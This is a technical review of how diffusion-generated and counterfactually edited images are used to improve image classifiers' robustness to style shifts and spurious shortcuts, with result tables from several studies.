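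All these methods need real or simulated examples of the new condition. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) report in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* that researchers rarely use GANs for style transfer when they have no images of the new condition. Some diffusion models can produce such images from a text description.

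## Adding images generated by diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Many diffusion models follow a text prompt, so developers can ask for "a sketch of a dog" without having any sketches. They can use such a model to generate new labelled images or to edit existing training images.

### Generating and editing

To build a diffusion model, developers add noise to real images and train a network to predict that noise. With $x_0$ for the original image and $\varepsilon$ for Gaussian noise, the noisy image at step $t$ is

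$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. When it is 0.64, the noisy image is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. When it is 0.04, the factors are 0.2 and 0.98, and little of the original remains.

The trained model runs this process backward. It starts from pure noise, and at each step it predicts the remaining noise and removes part of it. A text prompt or class label steers every prediction. Stable Diffusion, the generator in most of the studies below, works on a compressed version of the image to save computing time. Its developers trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web.

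Developers generate a new training image by putting a class name into a prompt such as "a photo of a dog". They then use that class as the image's label. If a generator was trained on a labelled dataset such as CIFAR-10, they can enter the class label instead of a prompt.

SDEdit edits a photograph by adding some noise to it and having a diffusion model start from the result instead of from pure noise. The strength $s$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the model's steps to use. With 25 steps and a strength of 0.4, SDEdit adds 10 steps' worth of noise and then removes it in 10 steps, guided by the prompt. A low strength returns almost the same photograph, while a strength near 1 keeps little more than its rough layout. The edited image keeps the original's label. InstructPix2Pix instead edits images by following instructions, such as changing the season to autumn, which don't need to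 mention the class.

### Generated images for ImageNet

Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, tested whether generated images make classifiers more robust to natural distribution shifts. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 1.3 million images, about as many as ImageNet has, by inserting the class names into 80 prompt templates. The templates covered photographs, including dark, blurry and cropped ones, as well as sketches, paintings, tattoos, toys and embroidery. They made a second set with a copy of Stable Diffusion that they had fine-tuned on ImageNet images.

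| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.4 | 25.0 | 42.2 | 68.5 | 40.6 |
| Generated, untuned | 32.4 | 21.6 | 37.4 | 26.2 | 19.4 |
| Generated, tuned | 38.1 | 9.4 | 18.4 | 28.0 | 16.7 |
| Real and untuned | 78.4 | 40.1 | 56.2 | 66.5 | 39.4 |
| Real and tuned | 78.0 | 28.2 | 41.5 | 66.0 | 37.5 |

*Accuracy of a ResNeXt-50 in percent, from Bansal and Grover. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the ImageNet classes.*

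Adding the untuned generator's images raised accuracy by 15 points on sketches and 14 points on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, with no loss of clean accuracy. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, two sets of new photographs taken under different conditions, accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points. Averaged over five classifiers, however, accuracy on ObjectNet rose by about 1 point, so the effect on new photographs was close to zero.

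The tuned generator's images were more like ImageNet, and a classifier trained only on them did better on ImageNet itself. But adding them to the real images raised accuracy on sketches by only 3 points and did not help on ImageNet-R. Tuning on a set of mostly photographs probably reduced the range of styles the generator produced.

Tuning can still be worthwhile for improving clean accuracy. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues, 2023) tuned a large text-to-image model on ImageNet and found that adding its images to the training data significantly improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

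The mixed training sets in the table have twice as many images as the real set, so the classifier trained for twice as many steps. To check whether this explained the gain, Bansal and Grover kept the total at 1.3 million images and varied the generated share. Average accuracy on the four shifted test sets still rose at first as generated images replaced real ones, but it dropped by 15 points when the generated share went from 75% to 100%. Some generated images are therefore useful even when the training set stays the same size, but they cannot replace all the real ones.

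They also report effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted images beyond what clean accuracy would predict. It averaged 8.6 points for the mixture and 35.6 points for generated images alone. The second figure is misleading because the prediction comes from a straight line fitted to ordinary classifiers, which are far more accurate on ImageNet than those trained only on generated images. On ObjectNet, the latter have a reported effective robustness of 49.9 points, but the ResNeXt-50 scored only 19.4%, so the line must have predicted an impossible accuracy of about −30%.

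In a smaller experiment with 100 ImageNet classes, DeepAugment, a simpler method, provided four fifths of the improvement that Stable Diffusion did, without a generator trained on web images. Average accuracy on the ordinary test set and the four shifted ones was 56.2% with real images, 64.1% with DeepAugment and 66.0% with Stable Diffusion. Generated images also improved accuracy on simulated corruptions only slightly, from 20.5% to 21.75% at the worst severity of ImageNet-C.

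### Choosing the strength, prompts and share

*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares seven published editing methods using the same generator and classifiers. The training sets had few real images per class, and each method made five edited versions of every image. Most of the tests measure clean accuracy, so they are mainly useful for choosing settings rather than judging robustness.

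The gains were large when real images were scarce. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on 25 photographs per class from Caltech-101, a set of common objects and animals, scored 50.0%. The six editing methods tested on this dataset raised the score to between 62.7% and 76.1%. The two best methods aimed for variety. GIF adjusts the starting noise and varies the prompts, and Diff-Mix places an object of one class in the background of another. The only other augmentations in the comparison were Mixup and CutMix, so these results do not show whether editing beats style transfer or TrivialAugment.

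The best editing strength depends on whether the generator can already produce the classes. For common objects, strong editing worked best. Accuracy on Caltech-101 was 55.0% at a strength of 0.1, 58.7% at 0.5 and 65.4% at 0.9. For bird species, strong editing with the untuned generator often produced the wrong species. The best strength there was 0.1, which barely changes the photograph and gave almost no benefit.

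Tuning the generator on the available bird photographs solved much of this problem. One approach, textual inversion, learns a list of numbers for each species that replaces its name in the prompt. With five photographs per species, accuracy was 52.2% without editing, 52.8% with the untuned generator and 59.4% with textual inversion. Adjusting part of the generator's network as well raised it to 60.1%, and Diff-Mix reached 63.4%. Strong editing was safe again after tuning. Tuning therefore helps when the generator lacks the class. In the ImageNet experiment, the generator already covered the classes, and tuning seems to have made its images less varied.

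Longer prompts helped only when generating images. When Li and colleagues added detailed captions while tuning the generator, Diff-Mix's accuracy on birds fell from 63.0% to 56.3%. Adding descriptions of surroundings or style only during image generation raised its accuracy on common objects by about 1.6 points.

Filtering the edited images was of limited use. Either a classifier trained on the real images or CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, scored how well each edited image matched its label, and the lowest-scoring images were removed. On common objects, the loss of training images often outweighed the benefit of removing bad ones. The classifier also gave low scores to unusual images that would have been useful for training. For bird species, it worked better to use CLIP only to check whether the image showed a bird. It is therefore safer to remove only obvious failures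 than to filter strictly.

For classifiers trained from scratch, adding all the edited images to the real ones worked best. With GIF's images, this gave 76.1% accuracy on Caltech-101. Randomly replacing some real images with edited ones during training gave about 56%, although the classifier then trained on far fewer images per pass. Replacing all the real images gave 51.4%, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 31.8%. For classifiers already trained on ImageNet, random replacement was slightly better than adding all the edited images, and replacing about half the real images was a reasonable default.

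Real photographs were still more useful for training than edited ones. A classifier trained on a fifth of Caltech-101's training photographs, plus 20 edited versions of each, reached 49.6% accuracy. Training on all the real photographs without edited versions gave 54.3%, although the set with edited versions was about four times as large.

Making the images takes much more time than training on them. Editing 25,000 real images took about 20 hours on one graphics card, while ordinary training took one hour. Reducing the diffusion steps from 25 to 10 made editing about 2.5 times as fast and hardly changed accuracy.

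### Prompts that name the test style

In Bansal and Grover's experiment, many of the prompts described the test images. ImageNet-R contains toys and embroideries, and the 80 templates ask for both by name. On 100 classes, they compared these templates with a single one:

| Training images | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 28.6 | 49.8 |
| With "a photo of a ..." | 35.7 | 59.5 |
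| With "a rendition of a ..." | 46.3 | 67.8 |
| With all 80 templates | 48.4 | 71.2 |

*Accuracy in percent on the classes that each test shares with the 100 training classes, from Bansal and Grover.*

The photograph prompt gave a little over a third of the full gain on sketches and just under half of the gain on ImageNet-R. Generated images can therefore help with a style that the prompt doesn't mention. The rest of the gain depended on a wider range of prompts, though the single word "rendition" provided most of it.

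Li and colleagues used the target styles more directly in a test on DomainNet, which has images of 345 classes in six styles. They trained on 20 real photographs per class and changed every method's prompts to "a [style] image of a [class]", using the names of DomainNet's styles.

| Training method | Photographs | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
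| Real photographs only | 24.5 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| DiffuseMix | 32.4 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| GIF | 46.8 | 26.8 | 7.3 | 22.3 | 5.1 | 18.5 |
| Diff-Mix | 49.7 | 31.6 | 11.0 | 24.7 | 5.0 | 24.9 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Li and colleagues.*

Diff-Mix raised accuracy on sketches from 2.3% to 24.9% and on paintings from 6.0% to 24.7%. It also doubled accuracy on photographs, so part of the improvement in other styles probably came from a better classifier overall. But accuracy on sketches also rose relative to accuracy on photographs, from a tenth of it before editing to half of it afterward.

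Accuracy on Quickdraw, which contains simple line drawings, never rose above 5.1%. Li and colleagues think that the generator handles clipart, paintings and sketches well because it learned these styles from its training data, but that Quickdraw images are too different from anything it can produce. Naming a style in the prompt evidently doesn't help much if the generator cannot produce that style.

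Li and colleagues train their classifier on generated images that imitate the target styles, but they describe those styles as completely unseen because the classifier never trains on real images from them. Training on these imitations resembles training on fog before testing on fog, which the rules of ImageNet-C forbid. Developers who expect sketches can reasonably generate sketches for training. To estimate how the classifier would handle an unexpected style, however, they would need prompts that leave out the test styles. Li and colleagues report no such run, so it is unclear how much of the DomainNet gain came from naming the styles in the prompts.

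### Learning new styles as prompts

Named styles are limited to those that somebody thought of. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, learn new styles instead. A text-to-image model converts each word of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and a vector can also describe a style that has no name. Their method, PAPT, leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only vectors in the prompt:

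1. For each class, learn a vector that makes the generator reproduce the class as it appears in the training images.
2. Start a list of styles with a few chosen by hand, such as watercolor, oil painting and pixelated images.
3. Learn a vector for a new style, which should look different from every style on the list while the class stays recognizable.
4. Add the new style to the list and repeat.

The third step minimizes a loss with two parts:

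$$L = -\log p_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

Here $p_{\text{class}}$ is the estimated probability that the image shows the right class, $p_i$ is the probability that it has style $i$ from the list, and $\lambda$ is 10. The first part preserves the label, and the second is meant to push the image away from all known styles.

The printed formula does not seem to do this. The style probabilities always sum to one, so they cannot all be low. With two known styles, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a sum of logarithms of −1.39, while 0.99 and 0.01 give −4.62. The second sum is lower and therefore better under the formula, although the image clearly has one of the known styles. The code may differ, but the printed formula does not explain why the learned styles should be new.

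Xu and colleagues tested the method on PACS, which has seven classes in four styles. They trained a ResNet-18 on images in one style plus generated images, and tested it on the other three styles.

| Generated images added | Photos | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 58.6 | 66.4 | 27.5 | 46.6 |
| From "a photo of a [class]" | 40.2 | 59.2 | 68.8 | 66.9 | 58.8 |
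| With learned classes and named styles | 55.6 | 68.9 | 71.6 | 69.4 | 66.3 |
| With one learned style as well | 58.7 | 69.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| With several learned styles | 62.1 | 69.8 | 78.6 | 80.3 | 72.7 |

*Accuracy in percent on the other three styles, by the style of the real training images, from Xu and colleagues.*

The learned styles contributed 6.4 of the 26.1 points gained. Almost half came from the plain photograph prompt, and most of that from the classifier whose real training images were all sketches. Its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 66.9%. Photographs are one of the three styles it was tested on, so the prompt supplied a test style here too.

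PAPT's overall lead over earlier methods also depends on sketches. PAPT averaged 72.7%, compared with 71.1% for the best earlier method. It led by 17 points when the training images were sketches, but trailed by 9 points when they were art and by 4 when they were cartoons. The comparison is uneven because many earlier methods had no access to a generator trained on web images.

The results on VLCS are better evidence for the method. VLCS combines four collections of photographs that differ mainly in background and viewpoint. Average accuracy was 62.0% without generated images, 68.3% with the plain photograph prompt, 69.1% with learned classes and named styles, and 73.4% with the learned styles. None of the prompts included the difference between the collections, so generated images can help with natural shifts between photographs. But VLCS has only five classes, and the photographs that Bansal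 and Grover added for ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no such effect.

### Stylizing generated images

In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues combined one million diffusion-generated images with AdaIN style transfer and TrivialAugment. They wanted to improve robustness to simulated corruptions, against which generated images had helped little. Generated images made up half of their training images on the CIFAR datasets and 60% on Tiny ImageNet. They stylized a larger share of the generated images than of the original ones. Full-strength stylization worked best for original images. For generated images, they drew the strength at random between 0.1 and 1, because too much stylization lowered clean accuracy.

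They trained a classifier with every combination of the three methods:

| Methods added | CIFAR-100: clean / corrupted | Tiny ImageNet: clean / corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.43 / 48.84 | 61.95 / 24.61 |
| Generated images | 80.26 / 51.96 | 73.37 / 33.74 |
| Stylization | 78.94 / 62.27 | 64.21 / 34.82 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.85 / 65.87 | 67.99 / 39.40 |
| Generated images and stylization | 81.25 / 63.69 | 73.09 / 39.23 |
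| Generated images and TrivialAugment | 82.27 / 67.10 | 73.72 / 45.57 |
| Stylization and TrivialAugment | 82.09 / 70.10 | 68.10 / 44.41 |
| All three | 82.40 / 71.56 | 73.07 / 48.00 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Siedel and colleagues.*

Used alone, generated images raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images by 3.1 points, stylization by 13.4 and TrivialAugment by 17.0. These gains sum to 33.5 points, but combining all three methods added only 22.7, so their benefits overlap. Removing only generated images from the combination lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 4.5 for removing only stylization and 7.9 for removing only TrivialAugment. Most of the robustness gain on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from changing the images' appearance, and the diffusion model adds little.

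Generated images helped more on Tiny ImageNet. Adding them alone raised clean accuracy by 11.4 points. Removing them from the full combination lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 3.6 points, while removing stylization lowered it by 2.4.

The rule-based combination of TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise is a harder baseline. On the 15 standard corruptions, it scored 91.7% on CIFAR-10, 71.2% on CIFAR-100 and 40.3% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 91.4%, 71.1% and 49.3% for the three-method combination. Adding random erasing and noise to the three methods gave 92.4%, 72.9% and 48.4%. The generated and stylized images therefore added about 1 to 2 points on the CIFAR datasets and 8 to 9 on Tiny ImageNet. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for each method, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

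When trained twice as long, for 600 passes through the data, the paper's best combinations reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10 and 74.9% on CIFAR-100. The abstract gives 50.86% for Tiny ImageNet, but the results table gives 50.15%, which is the safer figure to use. NoisyMix, the best earlier method, scored 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3% on the same three datasets.

The approach also helped a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet. After 20 more passes on Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy on corrupted images was 54.6% with ordinary training, 57.7% with the rule-based combination and 62.0% with the three methods. Accuracy on clean images was about 88% in all three cases. The transformer already knew these classes from ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't test the approach on new classes.

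Stylization and TrivialAugment made each training epoch take 2.7 times as long on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 times as long on Tiny ImageNet, not counting the time needed to generate the images.

The combination also works poorly with some common augmentations. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Adding both to the combination lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny ImageNet. AugMix's penalty for inconsistent predictions helped little, although it triples the number of images processed in training.

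The usual way of choosing the share of generated images is biased. Siedel and colleagues set aside 20% of the training images to compare settings, but the diffusion models had already been trained on those images. The generated images therefore resembled the validation images more closely than they would resemble new images, which made a large generated share look better than it was. For a fair comparison, neither the generator nor the classifier should have been trained on the validation images.

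All these experiments used images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. It is still unknown whether the combination works as well on full-size ImageNet photographs.

### Why realistic images are not always the most useful

Researchers often judge generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. They pass both sets through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and compare the features it computes. With $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ for the mean features of the real and generated images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ for matrices that describe how the features vary together, the distance is

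$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower FID is better.

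Exact copies of the real images would have an FID of zero but would add nothing to the training set. Stylized images have a high FID because they look unlike the originals, but this difference makes them useful against corruptions. FID is also computed without labels, so the FID of the whole set would stay the same if half the dogs were labelled as cats.

Siedel and colleagues found that the proportion of stylized images with the lowest FID did not give the best accuracy or robustness. When 80% of the generated images were stylized, the FID was a rather poor 28.87, but a classifier trained only on this set almost matched the clean accuracy of ordinary training on original images and was more robust.

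Li and colleagues found similar mismatches between FID and accuracy. On Caltech-101, GIF had the worst FID of six methods (54.8) but the highest accuracy. In a test on aircraft models, very light editing gave an FID of 3.4 and raised accuracy only from 52.6% to 53.7%, while DiffuseMix had an FID of 49.9 and reached 57.9%. The two measures agreed in some cases, such as on CIFAR-100, where Diff-Mix had both the lowest FID and the highest accuracy.

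More advanced generators did not help either. Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with version 3.5 produced sharper images but made little difference on common objects. On birds, it lowered one method's accuracy from 60.4% to 44.7%, because the new images lost details that distinguish species.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) finds that diffusion images improve adversarial training against tiny pixel changes, but suggests that image quality may not be the main reason. For now, the only reliable way to compare sets of generated images is to train a classifier on each.

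### Wrong labels and unrealistic details

A generated image can look convincing without showing the object named by its label. Bansal and Grover asked 20 people whether images matched their labels. The participants said yes for 96% of the real images, 86% of the images generated from class names, and 54% of the images generated from a real image alone. These rates are rough because the study used only ten images of each kind.

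Wrong labels are most likely when classes differ in small details. Li and colleagues used images of animals, plants and fungi that can be labelled at several levels. When classifiers had to distinguish 810 species, accuracy was 41.9% without generated images, and all four methods tested lowered it, to between 32.9% and 39.0%. When they had to distinguish only 123 orders, which are broader groups, the best method raised accuracy from 55.0% to 55.4%. Accuracy tended to improve for insects and fungi that stood out from their background, but it fell for some plants. The generator poorly reproduced the leaf and flower shapes and colors that identify plants.

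Medical images have the same problem. Blood cell types differ in nucleus shape and in how the cell takes up dye, and a generator tuned on a few examples often got these details wrong. With 25 real images per type, Diff-Mix lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 70.4%. Lightly editing the images with an untuned generator raised accuracy to 86.7%, probably because it left the cells mostly intact.

A correctly labeled generated image may still have inaccurate textures. Siedel and colleagues think this is why stylization worked especially well on generated CIFAR images, since it replaces the textures but keeps the shapes, which are more accurate. They did not test this explanation separately.

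Real images from the generator's training data avoid the artifacts and invented details of generated images. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared images from Stable Diffusion with relevant real images retrieved from LAION-2B, which the generator was trained on. Training on generated images improved some classifiers, but training on retrieved images worked as well or better on every task. Retrieval is therefore worth trying before generating images, for developers who can search such a collection.

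## Generating images that break a known shortcut

A classifier can learn shortcuts other than texture. It may recognize cows by the grass under them, handwritten digits by their color, or cats by the sofa they lie on. In a medical scan, it may rely on signs of the patient's sex if most of the sick patients in the training data were women. Developers who know of or suspect such a shortcut can generate images that break it, such as cows on sand.

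Random stylization may weaken a shortcut based on color, but it keeps the image's layout, so backgrounds, nearby objects and anatomy can still predict the label. For example, a stylized cow still stands in a meadow, and a stylized X-ray still shows a man's or a woman's chest.

### Changing the background but not the cow

A counterfactual image shows how a picture would have looked if one thing had been different. Developers use such images as follows:

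1. Name the shortcut, or look for it in the classifier's mistakes.
2. Generate a version of each image in which the shortcut changes and the labeled object does not.
3. Check that the object is still the same, and keep the original label.
4. Retrain the classifier on the original and edited images.

Suppose a training set has 100 images of cows, 95 on grass and 5 on sand, and 100 images of camels, 95 on sand and 5 on grass. The table shows the effect of adding one edited copy of each image.

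| Edited copies added | Cows: grass / sand | Camels: grass / sand | Share of grass images that show a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 5 | 5 / 95 | 95% |
| Cows only, on the other ground | 100 / 100 | 5 / 95 | 95% |
| Both animals, half on each ground | 145 / 55 | 55 / 145 | 72.5% |
| Both animals, on the other ground | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 50% |

Editing only the cow images teaches the classifier that sand does not mean camel, but grass still almost always indicates a cow. Choosing the ground at random weakens the link between ground and animal without removing it. Only the full swap makes the ground useless for telling the animals apart.

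### Separate networks for shape, texture and background

In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) built an early generator for such images. One of its networks draws a mask $m$, which is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. Another makes the object's texture $f$, and another the background $b$. A fixed formula combines them at every pixel:

$$x = m\,f + (1-m)\,b$$

Each network receives its own class label, so the generator can put an ostrich shape with a strawberry texture on a diving background. The classifier has several final layers, each trained to predict the label given to one of the three networks.

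Sauer and Geiger first tested counterfactual images on handwritten digits whose color nearly always matched the label in training but was random in the test. Accuracy was 35.9% with ordinary training. Adding images from an ordinary generator, which repeat the shortcut, raised it only to 40.7%, while accuracy with counterfactual images was 95.1%.

The test for photographs uses nine broad ImageNet classes and places each object on a background from its own class or from a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two cases shows how much the classifier depends on the background.

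| Training images | Ordinary photos | Matching background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 89.2 | 73.1 | 63.7 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 94.7 | 85.9 | 78.5 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet and counterfactual images | 94.2 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 3.3 |

*Accuracy of a ResNet-50 in percent, from Sauer and Geiger.*

Stylized images did not reduce the dependence on backgrounds, while counterfactual images more than halved it. However, accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points, and the rest of the change came from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds. The method also assumes that each image has one object that stands out from its background, which is often untrue of medical images and crowded scenes.

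### Accuracy on the worst group

Average accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut because the shortcut may also work on most test images. Researchers divide the test images into groups by class and shortcut, and report the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group, called worst-group accuracy. If a classifier recognizes 97% of landbirds on land, 95% of waterbirds on water, 80% of landbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land, its worst-group accuracy is 60%. Its average group accuracy, the mean of the four, is 83%.

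In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) outline the object automatically and use a diffusion model to redraw the background from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". The classifier first learns to compute similar features for the same object on different backgrounds. It then trains with GroupDRO, an existing method that gives more weight to groups with a high loss. GroupDRO needs a shortcut label for every training image.

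| Training method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| GroupDRO, no generated images | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| New backgrounds, feature matching and GroupDRO | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

*Worst-group accuracy in percent, from Yadav and colleagues. MetaShift links cats with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes; NICO++ shows objects in different contexts.*

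GroupDRO alone produced almost all of the gain on Waterbirds. Without the feature-matching step, the generated images gave 89.6%, slightly less than GroupDRO with no generated images. The full method added much more on the other two datasets.

Training images often have no labels for the shortcut. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) groups the images within each class by their CLIP features and tunes Stable Diffusion to reproduce each group. It then generates more images of the rare groups, which may include waterbirds on land, and retrains the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of generated images.

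| Training images | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond hair | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| With "a photo of [class]" images | 70.5 | 44.1 | 65.6 |
| With images of rare groups | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| The same, with the last layer retrained | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

*Worst-group accuracy in percent, from Luo and colleagues.*

Ordinary generated images gave little or no benefit, so the choice of images matters more than their number. But most of the gain came from retraining the last layer on balanced data. In CelebA, only 6% of the blond celebrities are men. The large gain there came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.5% to 90.1%.

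### Using edits that fool the classifier

Developers can also use the classifier's errors to find the shortcut. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) edit each image until the classifier's prediction changes. A "teacher", either a person or a program, then judges whether the labeled feature changed. For example, an edit might turn a blond woman into a blond man, and the classifier might then predict "not blond" even though the hair is still blond. They add that image to the training set with its original label, "blond", and train the classifier again.

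They tested this on five tasks, using 1,000 training images and a strong link between label and shortcut in the first four:

| Task | Shortcut | Before | Random diffusion edits | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 54.9 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Tumor in a tissue sample | Hospital | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
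| Type of ovarian follicle | Follicle size | 65.9 | 65.9 | 83.9 |

*Average group accuracy in percent, from Bender and colleagues; they do not report the worst group in this comparison.*

Extra training images alone do not explain these gains. As a control, Bender and colleagues used a teacher on the squares that accepted or rejected each edited image at random. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, whereas a human teacher and two informed programs all improved the classifier.

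However, a random teacher also accepts images in which the labeled feature changed, and these enter the training set with the wrong label. Some of the drop must come from those errors. Random diffusion edits are a milder control for adding data, and they had no effect on three of the five tasks.

The teacher in the main experiments was a classifier trained on data without the artificial link. Few developers have such a classifier, and the results with a human teacher cover only the squares. The editing method also matters, since accuracy on the tissue samples did not rise above the original 55.3% with three older methods.

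### Faster edits that change one concept

The best editing method in those experiments takes almost a minute per image. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, avoid its slow search. They pass the image through a frozen encoder such as CLIP, which returns a list of numbers $z$, and use a "dictionary" of directions in that space. Ideally, each direction $v_k$ stands for one concept, such as blond hair. An edit moves the numbers along one direction, and a diffusion model turns the result back into an image:

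$$z' = z + \delta_k v_k$$

Moving along one direction at a time can change a person's hair without changing their makeup or sex. An earlier fast method moved straight toward the classifier's decision boundary and often changed all three.

In the January version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the training images. The counterfactuals raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 91.9% on the squares and from 74.3% to 78.3% on blond hair. For a simple classifier that used CLIP features, accuracy on blond hair rose from 55.0% to 72.3%. Deleting the shortcut's direction from the features raised it to only 66.8%, perhaps because CLIP stores the same information in several directions.

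*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) extended the method in October. The method now moves each concept to the most extreme value found in a set of real images, which keeps most edits plausible. It makes about 14 face edits per second, while the slow method makes 0.02. On blond hair, it removed 35.5% of the classifier's remaining error, and the slow method removed 23.4%. The slow method did better on the squares, at 90.6% compared with 77.0%.

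The October version can also search for shortcuts that nobody has named. It tries edits along many directions and ranks the directions by how often the edits change the real classifier's prediction, counting only edits that changed the intended concept. Bender and colleagues tested this on a classifier for fireboats and lifeboats after deliberately linking the label to water jets. The water jet ranked first, and correcting the shortcuts raised average group accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%.

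A classifier for freight and passenger cars had also learned a shortcut that no one had planted. It relied on a view down the rail tracks and labeled some images of empty tracks as freight cars. Correcting the shortcut raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the original classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks.

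### Sex and disease in chest X-rays

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, made sex a shortcut for detecting pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs, in a collection of chest X-rays. At a bias of 95%, for example, 95% of the men in the training set were healthy and 95% of the women had an effusion. To break the shortcut, they trained a generator on the same biased scans and made one synthetic scan for every real one, with the proportions reversed, so that half of each sex had an effusion in the combined set.

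The reported metric is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Bias in the training set | Real scans only | With edited scans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| 80% | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| 90% | 85.1 | 85.0 |
| 95% | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| 100% | 50.3 | 52.7 |

*AUC in percent on unbiased test scans, from Ibrahim and colleagues, for fully labeled data and edits that follow assumed causes and effects.*

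The edited scans recovered about a quarter of the lost AUC at a bias of 95%, but almost none at 100%. At 100%, the generator's training data contained no sick men or healthy women, so it had little basis for separating signs of disease from signs of sex. Bender and colleagues' 2025 method still worked on two artificial shortcuts that were perfectly linked to the label, but its teacher was trained on data without that link.

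Editing was not clearly better than generating new scans. Averaged over all levels of bias and amounts of labeled data, AUC was 78.9% with real scans, 81.7% with edited scans and 82.3% with new synthetic ones.

### Edits that change too much

An edit can accidentally change an image's correct label. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change only lung size, two of their three methods also added or removed an effusion in about 30% of scans, and the third did so in 56%. The fluid in an effusion compresses the lungs, so the generator had learned to link effusions with lung size. Scans in which the edit adds or removes an effusion need a new label.

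Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calculates how many such errors a simple linear classifier can tolerate. Suppose the object's own features agree with the label in a share $p$ of images, and one remaining shortcut agrees in a share $\rho$. The classifier gets every group right, as long as the object's own features are not misleading, only if the share of bad edits $\delta$ satisfies

$$\delta < \frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}$$

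With $p = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.8$, up to about 17% of the edits can be wrong, but with $\rho = 0.9$, the limit is below 6%. If the original data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, even one bad edit can be too many. In one simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 images reduced worst-group accuracy to zero, although a standard penalty on large weights restored some tolerance for bad edits.

Generators also tend to change attributes together. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), making a woman's face male also removed her makeup, and it was hard to get the method to add a beard to a woman because the training data had few such faces. This is a serious problem because developers need rare combinations to break a shortcut.

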